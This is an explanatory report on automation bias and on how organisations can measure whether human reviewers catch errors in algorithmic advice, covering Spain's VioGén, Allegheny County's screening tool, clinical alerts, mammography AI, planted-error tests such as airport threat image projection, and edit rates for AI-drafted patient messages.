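An agreement rate also leaves out people the system hasn't assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time. More careful validation would have made no difference for those prisoners.

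### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. After she reports him, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the score helps determine how much protection the woman gets. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) explains that officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater.

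Most accounts say officers accept the score about 95% of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) traces this figure to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave the same figure to The New York Times for an investigation that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). A yearly count would show whether officers' behaviour stayed the same for a decade or people were repeating an old number.

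The Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of them (56%) as being at negligible or low risk. About 83% of active cases had those ratings in 2024. If the share was similar in earlier years, women with higher ratings were roughly four times as likely to be killed by a partner or former partner as women rated negligible or low.

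So the scores do distinguish between levels of danger, but most of the women in these reports had a low score. Spain's Interior Ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in some cases the killer was a different partner. That is a fair objection to using the figures to measure accuracy. The figures also can't show how many of the 55 cases officers would have recognised as dangerous without a score.

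In January 2025 Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, which can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and requires more information from police (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). In October 2026 the Madrid regional government requested an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, 2026). The Interior Ministry is preparing another risk protocol after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026).

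The 1% figure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are too low. To prove that, the ministry would need to compare them with later attacks and independent assessments of the same cases.

### Why agreement is the easy choice

Accepting a score takes almost no time, but rejecting it means looking for evidence. A police commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases of gender violence arrived every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer worked with more than 100 victims. Polish clerks also lacked time to consider each case in detail. Eticas cites earlier research suggesting that Spanish officers become less willing to question VioGén as their workload grows.

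The rules can add to the work of disagreeing. Polish clerks had to give a reason if they changed a profile but not if they accepted it. Such reasons help the agency find faults in the system, but busy staff will tend to agree if only disagreement needs a reason. In Spain, an officer who raises a score also commits the police to more protection, which may mean extra patrols for an overstretched unit.

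Fear of blame is another factor. According to AlgorithmWatch, Polish clerks worried about trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and similar police efforts, told the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation.

Suppose an official expects three times as much blame for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong score, and let p be the chance that the score is wrong. The expected blame is p for accepting the score and 3(1 − p) for overriding it, so overriding carries less expected blame only if p is above 75%. An official who wants to avoid blame would therefore accept a score even when 60% sure that it is wrong.

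A second decision-maker who relies on the same score may not help much. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman asked a court near Seville for a restraining order after VioGén had rated her risk as negligible. The judge refused, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly.

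These explanations come mainly from interviews and official documents, so it is hard to tell how much each factor matters. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, groups the influences on staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. That seems more realistic than attributing all the agreement to automation bias. *El Estado algorítmico*, which discusses VioGén and RisCanvi, argues that the human oversight the EU's AI Act requires is ineffective in practice. But a fault in an American child-welfare system suggests that staff can resist wrong scores under the right conditions.

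### The fault in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score for most calls. The workers decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The score, from 1 to 20, comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the call becomes a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

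For some time, part of the software wrongly read certain records as zero, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced, and left out calls that the law required workers to investigate.

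| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Calls marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers took the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls it would have rated as mandatory, compared with 71% afterwards. But they followed it less often when it was wrong. Even when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate a call that should have been rated mandatory as one that was correctly rated mandatory.

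Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. In the middle range, calls with inflated scores led to investigations about as often as calls with correct ones. Workers also investigated 57% of the calls wrongly marked as mandatory, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

The comparison is limited because the corrected score, which is what the tool should have shown, could also be wrong. The investigation results provide some independent support. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. These results exist only for families that workers chose to investigate, so they can't show how many children in danger the workers missed.

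De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, where the missing information was correct. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well.

The type of error probably mattered too. In Allegheny the mistake was in the data feed, so a worker who opened the file could see what the score had left out. Polish clerks and Spanish police entered much of the data themselves. If a frightened woman doesn't tell the officer about earlier attacks, the officer doesn't know about them and can't enter them in VioGén. The Allegheny result is good evidence that experienced staff can catch errors when they have a separate source of information, but much weaker evidence that they can catch errors they share with the system.

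### Finding patterns in a log

An organisation can learn a lot from its log by looking beyond the overall acceptance rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) gives a breakdown of 2,361 alerts warning doctors who were prescribing common painkillers (NSAIDs) to patients with a genetic variant that affects how they metabolise some of these drugs.

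Between 2020 and 2024, the yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66%, with no significant trend and so no obvious sign of growing alert fatigue. Acceptance varied much more between specialties. Emergency doctors accepted 96% of the alerts, family and internal medicine doctors 48%, and rheumatologists 43%. The patients' earlier prescriptions suggest an explanation for this gap other than emergency doctors being more careful.

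| Patient's history | Alerts | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier NSAID on record | 1,412 | 567 (40%) | 845 (60%) |
| No earlier NSAID on record | 949 | 912 (96%) | 37 (4%) |

Nearly all the overrides involved patients with an earlier NSAID on record. Family doctors and rheumatologists probably see more of these patients, so the hospital should compare specialties again within each row. The doctors may have reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, or they may have renewed the prescription without thinking. To find out which, someone would have to read the records and check whether the patients came to harm.

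Recorded reasons can also change how an override rate is interpreted. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or about 60%, but in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If only the other 92 count as rejections, the rate is 7.4%. The clinic could check later records to see whether doctors returned to the decisions they postponed.

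A cluster of overrides may point to a technical fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that was meant to prompt hospital staff to check a new inpatient's home medicines, but also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record. If outpatient doctors override nearly every one of these alerts, the hospital should check who receives them before sending those doctors for training.

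The 2026 review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers track how many alerts each role receives, how quickly people respond, why they override, and what happens to patients afterwards. It warns against treating an override as evidence of fatigue or unsafe care. The same caution applies to acceptance, which can reflect good advice, a heavy workload or fear of a supervisor.

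To learn whether staff were right, the organisation has to check the correctness of a random sample of accepted suggestions as well as the overrides, just as a bank in shadow mode has to sample the agreements. Polish clerks changed about one profile in 100, so reviewing only their changes would have left about 99% of the decisions unexamined.

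## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers accept wrong suggestions by planting some it knows are wrong and counting how many they accept. That share is b in the acceptance formula, and an ordinary log can't separate it from the quality of the system. Planting errors also takes much less work than finding real ones. If 2% of a system's suggestions are wrong, experts have to judge about 5,000 to find 100 errors, while an experimenter can write 100 in a few days. If reviewers accept 80 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 71% to 87%.

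In principle, an experimenter could also use planted suggestions to measure the system's accuracy. This would mean planting some right suggestions as well, to measure a, and rearranging the formula to give q = (A − b) / (a − b). For the office with lax reviewers, where A was 90%, a was 95% and b was 82.5%, this gives the correct q of 60%. But when reviewers treat right and wrong suggestions almost alike, a small error in b changes q a lot. If the experimenter had measured b as 80%, q would be 67%, and if b had been measured as 85%, q would be 50%. Planted errors are therefore good for testing reviewers, but a bank still needs expert judgments of real suggestions to test the system.

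A high b doesn't prove automation bias, because people also make mistakes without advice. To show that the advice caused a mistake, the experimenter has to know what similar people would have decided without it. Several well-known experiments lack that comparison.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023) reports a much-cited experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

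Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and in less than 20% when it was wrong, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Experience helped, but accuracy still fell from 82% to 45.5% among radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience. Because every image came with a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have graded the same images alone.

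A newer study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, includes that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted a set of mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers used the tool's real errors by choosing 60 cases that included 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly marked.

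On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less intently when using the tool, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The readers apparently treated the absence of a mark as advice that there was no cancer.

By contrast, readers did better with the tool on normal mammograms that it wrongly marked. They correctly cleared only 21% of these on their own, so the images were difficult, but they cleared 39% with the tool. The tool displayed a suspicion score from 10 to 100 beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six of ten to two. A reviewer can therefore make better decisions with advice that an evaluator would count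 as wrong.

The tool's overall effect depends on how often it misses a cancer, so these results don't show that it does more harm than good. If it misses 10% of cancers, a fall of 32 percentage points in readers' sensitivity on those cases would mean about 3.2 fewer cancers detected in every 100. The readers would make up the loss if the tool raised their sensitivity by about 3.6 points on the other 90.

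### Message drafts with planted errors

A wrong grade is one mistake in one box, but a drafted message can be mostly right and still contain a dangerous sentence that a reviewer can miss while editing.

Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation that *npj Digital Medicine* published in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply to review and edit. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the replies contained significant errors:

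- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and Epocrates reports a range of 13 to 15. Only five flagged the omission in the reply about the child. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one addressed all four.

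Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each flawed reply without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per reply edited the text but left the error in. In an ordinary log, those edits would look like evidence of careful review, so a hospital needs to see what changed before it counts an edit as a caught error.

The physicians' opinions of the drafts didn't reveal the missed errors either. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 95% of the physicians surveyed found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy and 75% found them safe to use. Most of the drafts were fine, so a physician who had missed all four errors had no reason to doubt them. Hospitals that survey staff after a pilot are likely to have the same problem, because people can't report errors they didn't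 notice.

The simulation is strong evidence that physicians can miss serious errors in drafts, but weaker evidence about why. Every physician worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have recognised the child's condition without one. The simulation also included few physicians, and its four errors can't represent everything a language model might get wrong.

### Trials with trained physicians

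An obvious remedy is to train people to question AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians, while the other half received recommendations without errors.

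Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The group given flawed recommendations also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

The averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases came with sound advice in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three, an overall gap of 14 points implies a gap of 28 points on the other three.

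But the 28-point gap may combine harm from following bad advice with the loss of help from good advice, because the comparison group received good advice rather than none. If physicians without AI would have scored 20 points below the group with good advice, for example, the errors lowered scores by only 8 points. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that the quality of the advice strongly affected the scores of physicians who had learned to question it and were free to ignore it.

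Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which again contained errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's overall benchmark accuracy, plus a traffic-light signal and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The researchers averaged assessments by three language models from different families to produce the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

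This is encouraging, although the interval is wide and the test may have been easy for the traffic light. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so the three checking models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, others trained on similar text may make it too, and the light would then be green. A hospital could test this by collecting real errors that a model has made and counting how many turn the light red.

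### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People also reject good advice. The clearest example is an air traffic control experiment by Hilburn, Westin and Borst, reprinted in Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017). Sixteen controllers from Ireland's Shannon centre first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by themselves. Later they handled the same traffic in disguised form, with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were different but adequate solutions by colleagues.

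The controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly than their colleagues'. They still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, so *a* in the acceptance formula was about 76%. An evaluator who counted every rejection as a system error would have concluded that nearly a quarter of the advice was bad, even though the same controller had earlier chosen each of the rejected solutions.

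The researchers ran new simulations with 14 Swedish controllers and trainees to learn whether controllers distrusted machines, disliked advice from anyone, or didn't solve the same problem the same way twice. In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) presented each participant with the same disguised conflict four times. Eight of the 14 acted first on one aircraft twice and on the other twice. Yet many were consistent in other ways, such as always sending the same aircraft behind the other. A controller might therefore reject an earlier solution that looked different on the screen but reflected the same reasoning.

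Another possible reason is that some of the replays weren't exact. Westin, Borst and Hilburn report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that the Irish experiment mixed exact copies with solutions averaged over several attempts. A controller might reasonably object to an averaged turn even if the turns behind it were good.

The same follow-up tested distrust of machines by telling five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from a person and others from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the label made no visible difference, but the sample was probably too small to show one. Two people agreed with the questionnaire statement "I accepted resolution advisories even though I did not agree with them". The researchers had told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict, which may have made disagreement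 seem pointless.

Controllers rejected their own solutions in one experiment and accepted solutions they disliked in the next. A bank should therefore be careful about using overrides to retrain its system. If its analysts behave like the Irish controllers and it labels every rejected suggestion as wrong, it will teach the system to avoid some good answers. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the bank should also plant correct suggestions alongside wrong ones when it tests reviewers.

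### How far simulations carry over to real work

All these experiments had far higher error rates than an organisation would tolerate in live use. The share of wrong advice was 22% in the message simulation, 30% in the last 40 mammograms of the Cologne-led experiment and 50% for the physicians who received flawed recommendations in Pakistan. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are less likely to spot something the rarer it is. Biro and colleagues likewise suggested that vigilance may have declined in their experiment because most drafts were sound. If so, reviewers of a system that errs once in 100 cases might miss a larger share of its errors than the participants in these experiments did.

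Other differences suggest that clinicians may miss fewer errors in practice than in a simulation. Some participants will try less hard in a simulation because a missed error harms no patient. At work, a physician may know the child, and a pharmacist may query a misspelled drug name. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots used few message drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Multiplying a hospital's number of drafts by the two-thirds miss rate would therefore not give a reliable estimate of harm.

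The mix of planted errors also affects the result. Suppose analysts accept 20% of suggestions with a wrong date and 80% of suggestions that overlook a linked account. A test with equal numbers of each puts b at 50%. If nine in ten of the system's real errors are overlooked accounts and the rest are wrong dates, the true figure is 74%. The experimenter therefore needs a record of how often the system makes each kind of error before writing the planted ones.

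### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports deal with several of these problems by adding fake threats to real bag scans. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, because the bag might also contain a real weapon.

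The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Many countries now require it, and under European Union rules a screener who finds too few of the fakes must retrain. These tests don't usually give screeners wrong advice, so the results measure vigilance rather than automation bias. But a screener looking for one gun among thousands of harmless bags has much in common with an analyst looking for one bad recommendation among hundreds of good ones.

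Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added these images to about 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many each screener had to see before the airport could compare screeners fairly.

They measured this as reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A value of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9.

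| Reliability | Fakes needed per screener, first six months | Last six months | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The numbers rose because screeners found more and more of the fakes, which left less difference between good and average performers. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the stock of images. The researchers recommend replacing the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

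The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, which provided a check on the results from planted images. In nearly 1,200 of these covert tests, an increase of one standard deviation in a screener's detection rate for planted images went with almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Detection rates for planted images can therefore rank screeners reasonably well while overstating how often they catch real items.

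Some fakes are too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 fakes and judged 34% to have a visual flaw or show an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of fakes placed among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those placed in a bag. A screener who learns to look for badly pasted guns will score well without getting better at finding real ones.

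Because the tests run all day, airports can also use them to see when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on aviation security, cites a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. A two-hour simulation of 18 messages would be unlikely to reveal such a pattern over a working day.

### Testing people who review AI

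A bank could test its analysts in much the same way. If an analyst reviews 40 recommendations a day, the bank could replace one of them with a known error. As soon as the analyst decides, the system would reveal the test and supply the real recommendation. The analyst would then decide the case again, so a wrong decision in the test would never reach the customer's file.

Based on the airport's averages, the bank would need about ten months of tests to judge an individual analyst with a reliability of 0.8, and nearly two years for 0.9. These figures are rough, since bank analysts may differ from one another more or less than screeners do. The bank could estimate the whole team's performance much sooner, because 20 analysts would together see 100 planted errors in a five-day week. It should therefore use the results mainly to judge its review process, and be slow to discipline anyone over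 them.

The best source of planted errors is the system's own history, because an invented error may look artificial, like a gun badly pasted into an X-ray image. A recommendation that adjudicators have already found wrong will have the system's usual style and kind of plausibility. The bank would have to keep adding new errors as analysts learned the old ones and as the system changed. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends a large library of items that represent the real threats.

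The tests would also change the behaviour they measure. Planting errors regularly makes errors more common and gives analysts feedback, and both should improve detection. This helps if the bank continues the tests, but the results won't apply to a team that works without them. Analysts may also begin to treat every odd recommendation as a test. Buser and colleagues warn of a related danger at airports, where a screener may assume that a bag is safe once the system has indicated that the alarming image wasn't planted. Airports reduce this risk with covert tests, and a bank could do the same by sending a fictional customer's case through the whole process.

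### Planted errors in medicine

Live tests are much harder to justify in a hospital. If Biro and colleagues had planted the reply about the child in a real inbox, most of the physicians would have told a parent that a medical emergency was a stomach bug. The hospital could hold each test reply until a second clinician had checked it, but the delay might be dangerous, and that check would have to work every time. Parents would also have good reason to object if a hospital deliberately gave their child's doctor wrong advice.

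Using an isolated copy of the software avoids that risk. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends such an environment for developing tools that handle patient messages, so that nobody tests them on real patients or disrupts the live record. The drawback is that physicians know they are in a test and have no patients waiting.

A hospital could test physicians in conditions closer to normal work by placing messages from fictional patients in the real inbox, with flawed draft replies attached. If a physician misses the error, no patient receives the reply. Each test still takes a few minutes that the physician could have spent on a real patient, so the hospital should keep the tests few and short. The fictional patients would also need believable records, because a physician may be suspicious of an unfamiliar name with no history. The hospital would have to keep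 those records out of its statistics and bills.

Physicians should know in advance that such tests take place, though not which messages are fictional. The screeners in Buser's study knew about the planted images, and the tests still distinguished between screeners. Secret testing would add little and could damage trust, particularly if managers used the results to blame individuals for missing errors that most of their colleagues also missed.

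## Edit rates and first-pass acceptance of drafts

Reviewers often edit a drafted text before they use it, and an organisation can log those edits without planting errors or paying experts. The edit rate is an imperfect measure of quality. Good drafts should need little editing, but people edit for many reasons, and the usual measures show how much of the text changed, regardless of how much the change mattered.

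### Measuring an edit

The edit rate counts a deleted comma the same as a rewritten diagnosis. Edit distance measures how much the text changed. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, counted in characters or whole words, needed to turn the draft into the final text. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, where 1 means nothing changed.

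Suppose a clinic's AI drafts this reply to a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner: "Dear Mr Hall, thank you so much for reaching out to us today. Please take 10 mg of warfarin tonight and have your blood test on Monday." The right dose is 1 mg. One doctor corrects the dose and leaves the rest unchanged. Another shortens the greeting to "Dear Mr Hall, thank you." but misses the dosing error.

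| Edit | Characters changed (of 135) | Words changed (of 27) | Similarity | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose corrected | 1 (0.7%) | 1 (4%) | 0.993 | Prevents a tenfold overdose |
| Greeting shortened | 37 (27%) | 8 (30%) | 0.726 | None, and the overdose remains |

*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers in responding* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) classed a sent message as "nearly identical" to its draft if the similarity was at least 0.975. The dose correction scores 0.993, so the corrected message would count as nearly identical. The score would be the same if a doctor wrongly changed a correct 1 mg to 10 mg.

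Other studies measure the overlap in words. ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, first developed to score machine summaries and translations, count the single words that two texts share, whatever their order. "Take the white tablet, not the blue one" and "Take the blue tablet, not the white one" therefore match perfectly. Texts written independently also share some words. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found a typical ROUGE-1 score of 0.16 even when doctors started from a blank page instead of the draft.

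Evaluators can also compare content by listing the statements that the reviewer added and removed. The dose correction removes one instruction and adds another, while the shorter greeting changes no instructions. This comparison is closer to what matters to the patient, but a person or another AI model has to decide which statements match.

### Early pilots with patient messages

Most published evidence on edits comes from hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. The first live pilots, in 2023 and early 2024, used GPT-4 inside the hospitals' record software.

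English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, studied nine Colorado clinics from September 2023 to March 2024. Staff used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. Only 5 of the 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians who answered a survey agreed that they rarely needed to make significant edits. Eleven of the 12 nurses said the drafts helped them reply more quickly, compared with 20 of those 43 clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have received harder messages. If so, the same software would have a higher use rate in a clinic where nurses answer most messages.

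Some drafts failed because the model lacked basic context, such as the type of clinic it was writing for. When one patient described a sudden discharge from the nose, the draft raised the possibility of leaking spinal fluid, which might have suited a neurosurgery clinic.

Afshar and colleagues followed 27 physicians in Wisconsin from April to December 2023. The physicians used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts (17.5%). Records of how much they changed the drafts yield two very different first-pass acceptance rates.

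| What happened to the draft | Drafts | Share of all drafts | Share of used drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 18 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Sent nearly identical | 184 | 2.4% | 14% |
| Sent with moderate changes | 502 | 7% | 38% |
| Used, but mostly rewritten | 623 | 8% | 47% |
| Not used | 6,278 | 83% | – |

The "mostly rewritten" figure is the number of drafts used minus the closer matches. Physicians sent 2.6% of all drafts with little or no editing, or about 15% of those they used. Only the 18 drafts in the top row strictly count as first-pass acceptances.

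Partway through the study, the researchers replaced the prompt, the instructions that told the model how to write. The share of drafts that physicians rated thumbs-down then fell from 12.0% to 8.2%, but their use of drafts also fell, from 20% to 15%. After the main study, the hospital added 17 nurses and more training, and use rose to 35.8% (920 of 2,573 drafts). Because both changes happened together, their effects can't be separated. Afshar and colleagues think the original physicians may have already formed a low opinion of the drafts and stopped checking whether they had improved.

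Yan, Knapp and Leong (2024) reported better results at Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, where physicians' acceptance of drafts rose from 62% to 84% on a set of 200 messages after three rounds of changes to the prompt. But these figures came from ratings rather than live use. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, explain that raters could send, edit or reject each draft, and that both sending and editing counted as "acceptance". A draft that needed heavy rewriting could therefore count as accepted. The Wisconsin physicians complained less after the prompt changed but also used fewer drafts, so better ratings don't guarantee more use.

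### Larger deployments

Later studies analysed many more messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 staff at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the number of patient messages as more than 55,000. Staff used drafts 19.4% of the time, and changes to the prompt raised use from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred short drafts, while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

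The New York system wrote a draft for every message, although 80% of messages never received a reply. If the 19.4% usage rate covers only messages that staff answered, they used about 4 in every 100 drafts. Many drafts would then have gone unused because the messages needed no answer, regardless of how well the drafts were written.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,570 Stanford drafts from late 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians had used 132 of them, or 8%. This is well below the 20% average in the hospital's first five-week pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, though the two studies may have counted use differently. The pilot found no change in reply time.

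Chen and colleagues also had a second language model look for errors in the drafts. It found an average of 0.27 errors per draft that clinicians used and 0.69 per draft they discarded. Clinicians may have been picking the better drafts, or easy messages may have produced drafts that were both more accurate and more convenient. The comparison also depends on the second model's judgments, which were guided by up to five past replies to similar messages. In a check of 100 drafts, its error labels exactly matched a physician's in only half.

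In the Dutch study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%) from March to June 2024. Only 227 of those 529 replies kept at least a tenth of the draft's text, by the study's measure. That is 25% of all replies, which is much closer to the American figures than 58% is. Use also varied widely by specialty, with oncologists starting from the draft in 21% of replies and neurologists in 95%.

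Even the 25% figure depends on which score is used. The researchers set their cut-off at a BLEU-1 score of 0.1, but the 302 replies below it had a typical ROUGE-1 score of 0.58, which suggests considerable overlap with the drafts. BLEU usually penalises texts that are much shorter than the one they are compared with. Some of the clinicians who sent those replies may have cut a long draft down to one useful sentence, which is a reasonable way to use it.

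All these live results come from drafts written before February 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. Newer systems can also search much more of the patient's record. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared two such systems, which Mayo Clinic had built with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the drafting tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. They thought about 70% of Mayo Clinic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's.

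This is a large improvement, but the researchers excluded messages that depended on an earlier conversation or an attached image, and the clinicians only estimated how much editing each draft needed. Cao and colleagues point out that a clinician may still have to check the facts in a draft that needs no changes. A live trial would show whether clinicians send 70% of such drafts as written.

### The Dartmouth method

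Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated editing without asking anyone to edit. They compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message, and assumed that the clinician would edit the draft until it matched. The method works as follows:

- Software splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
- A language model looks for matching content in the draft for each sentence. If it finds some, the sentence counts as an expected match. If not, it counts as an expected addition, because the clinician would have to write it.
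- The software removes the matching content from the draft. Each sentence left over counts as an expected deletion.

Recall is the share of the clinician's sentences that the draft covers, or matches / (matches + additions). Precision is the share of the draft's sentences that match the clinician's, or matches / (matches + deletions). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

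Suppose two of the five sentences in the clinician's reply match the draft, and six sentences in the draft have no match in the reply. Recall is then 40% (2 of 5), precision is 25% (2 of 8) and F1 is 0.31. In a test of 50 examples, the matching model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time about whether a sentence had a match.

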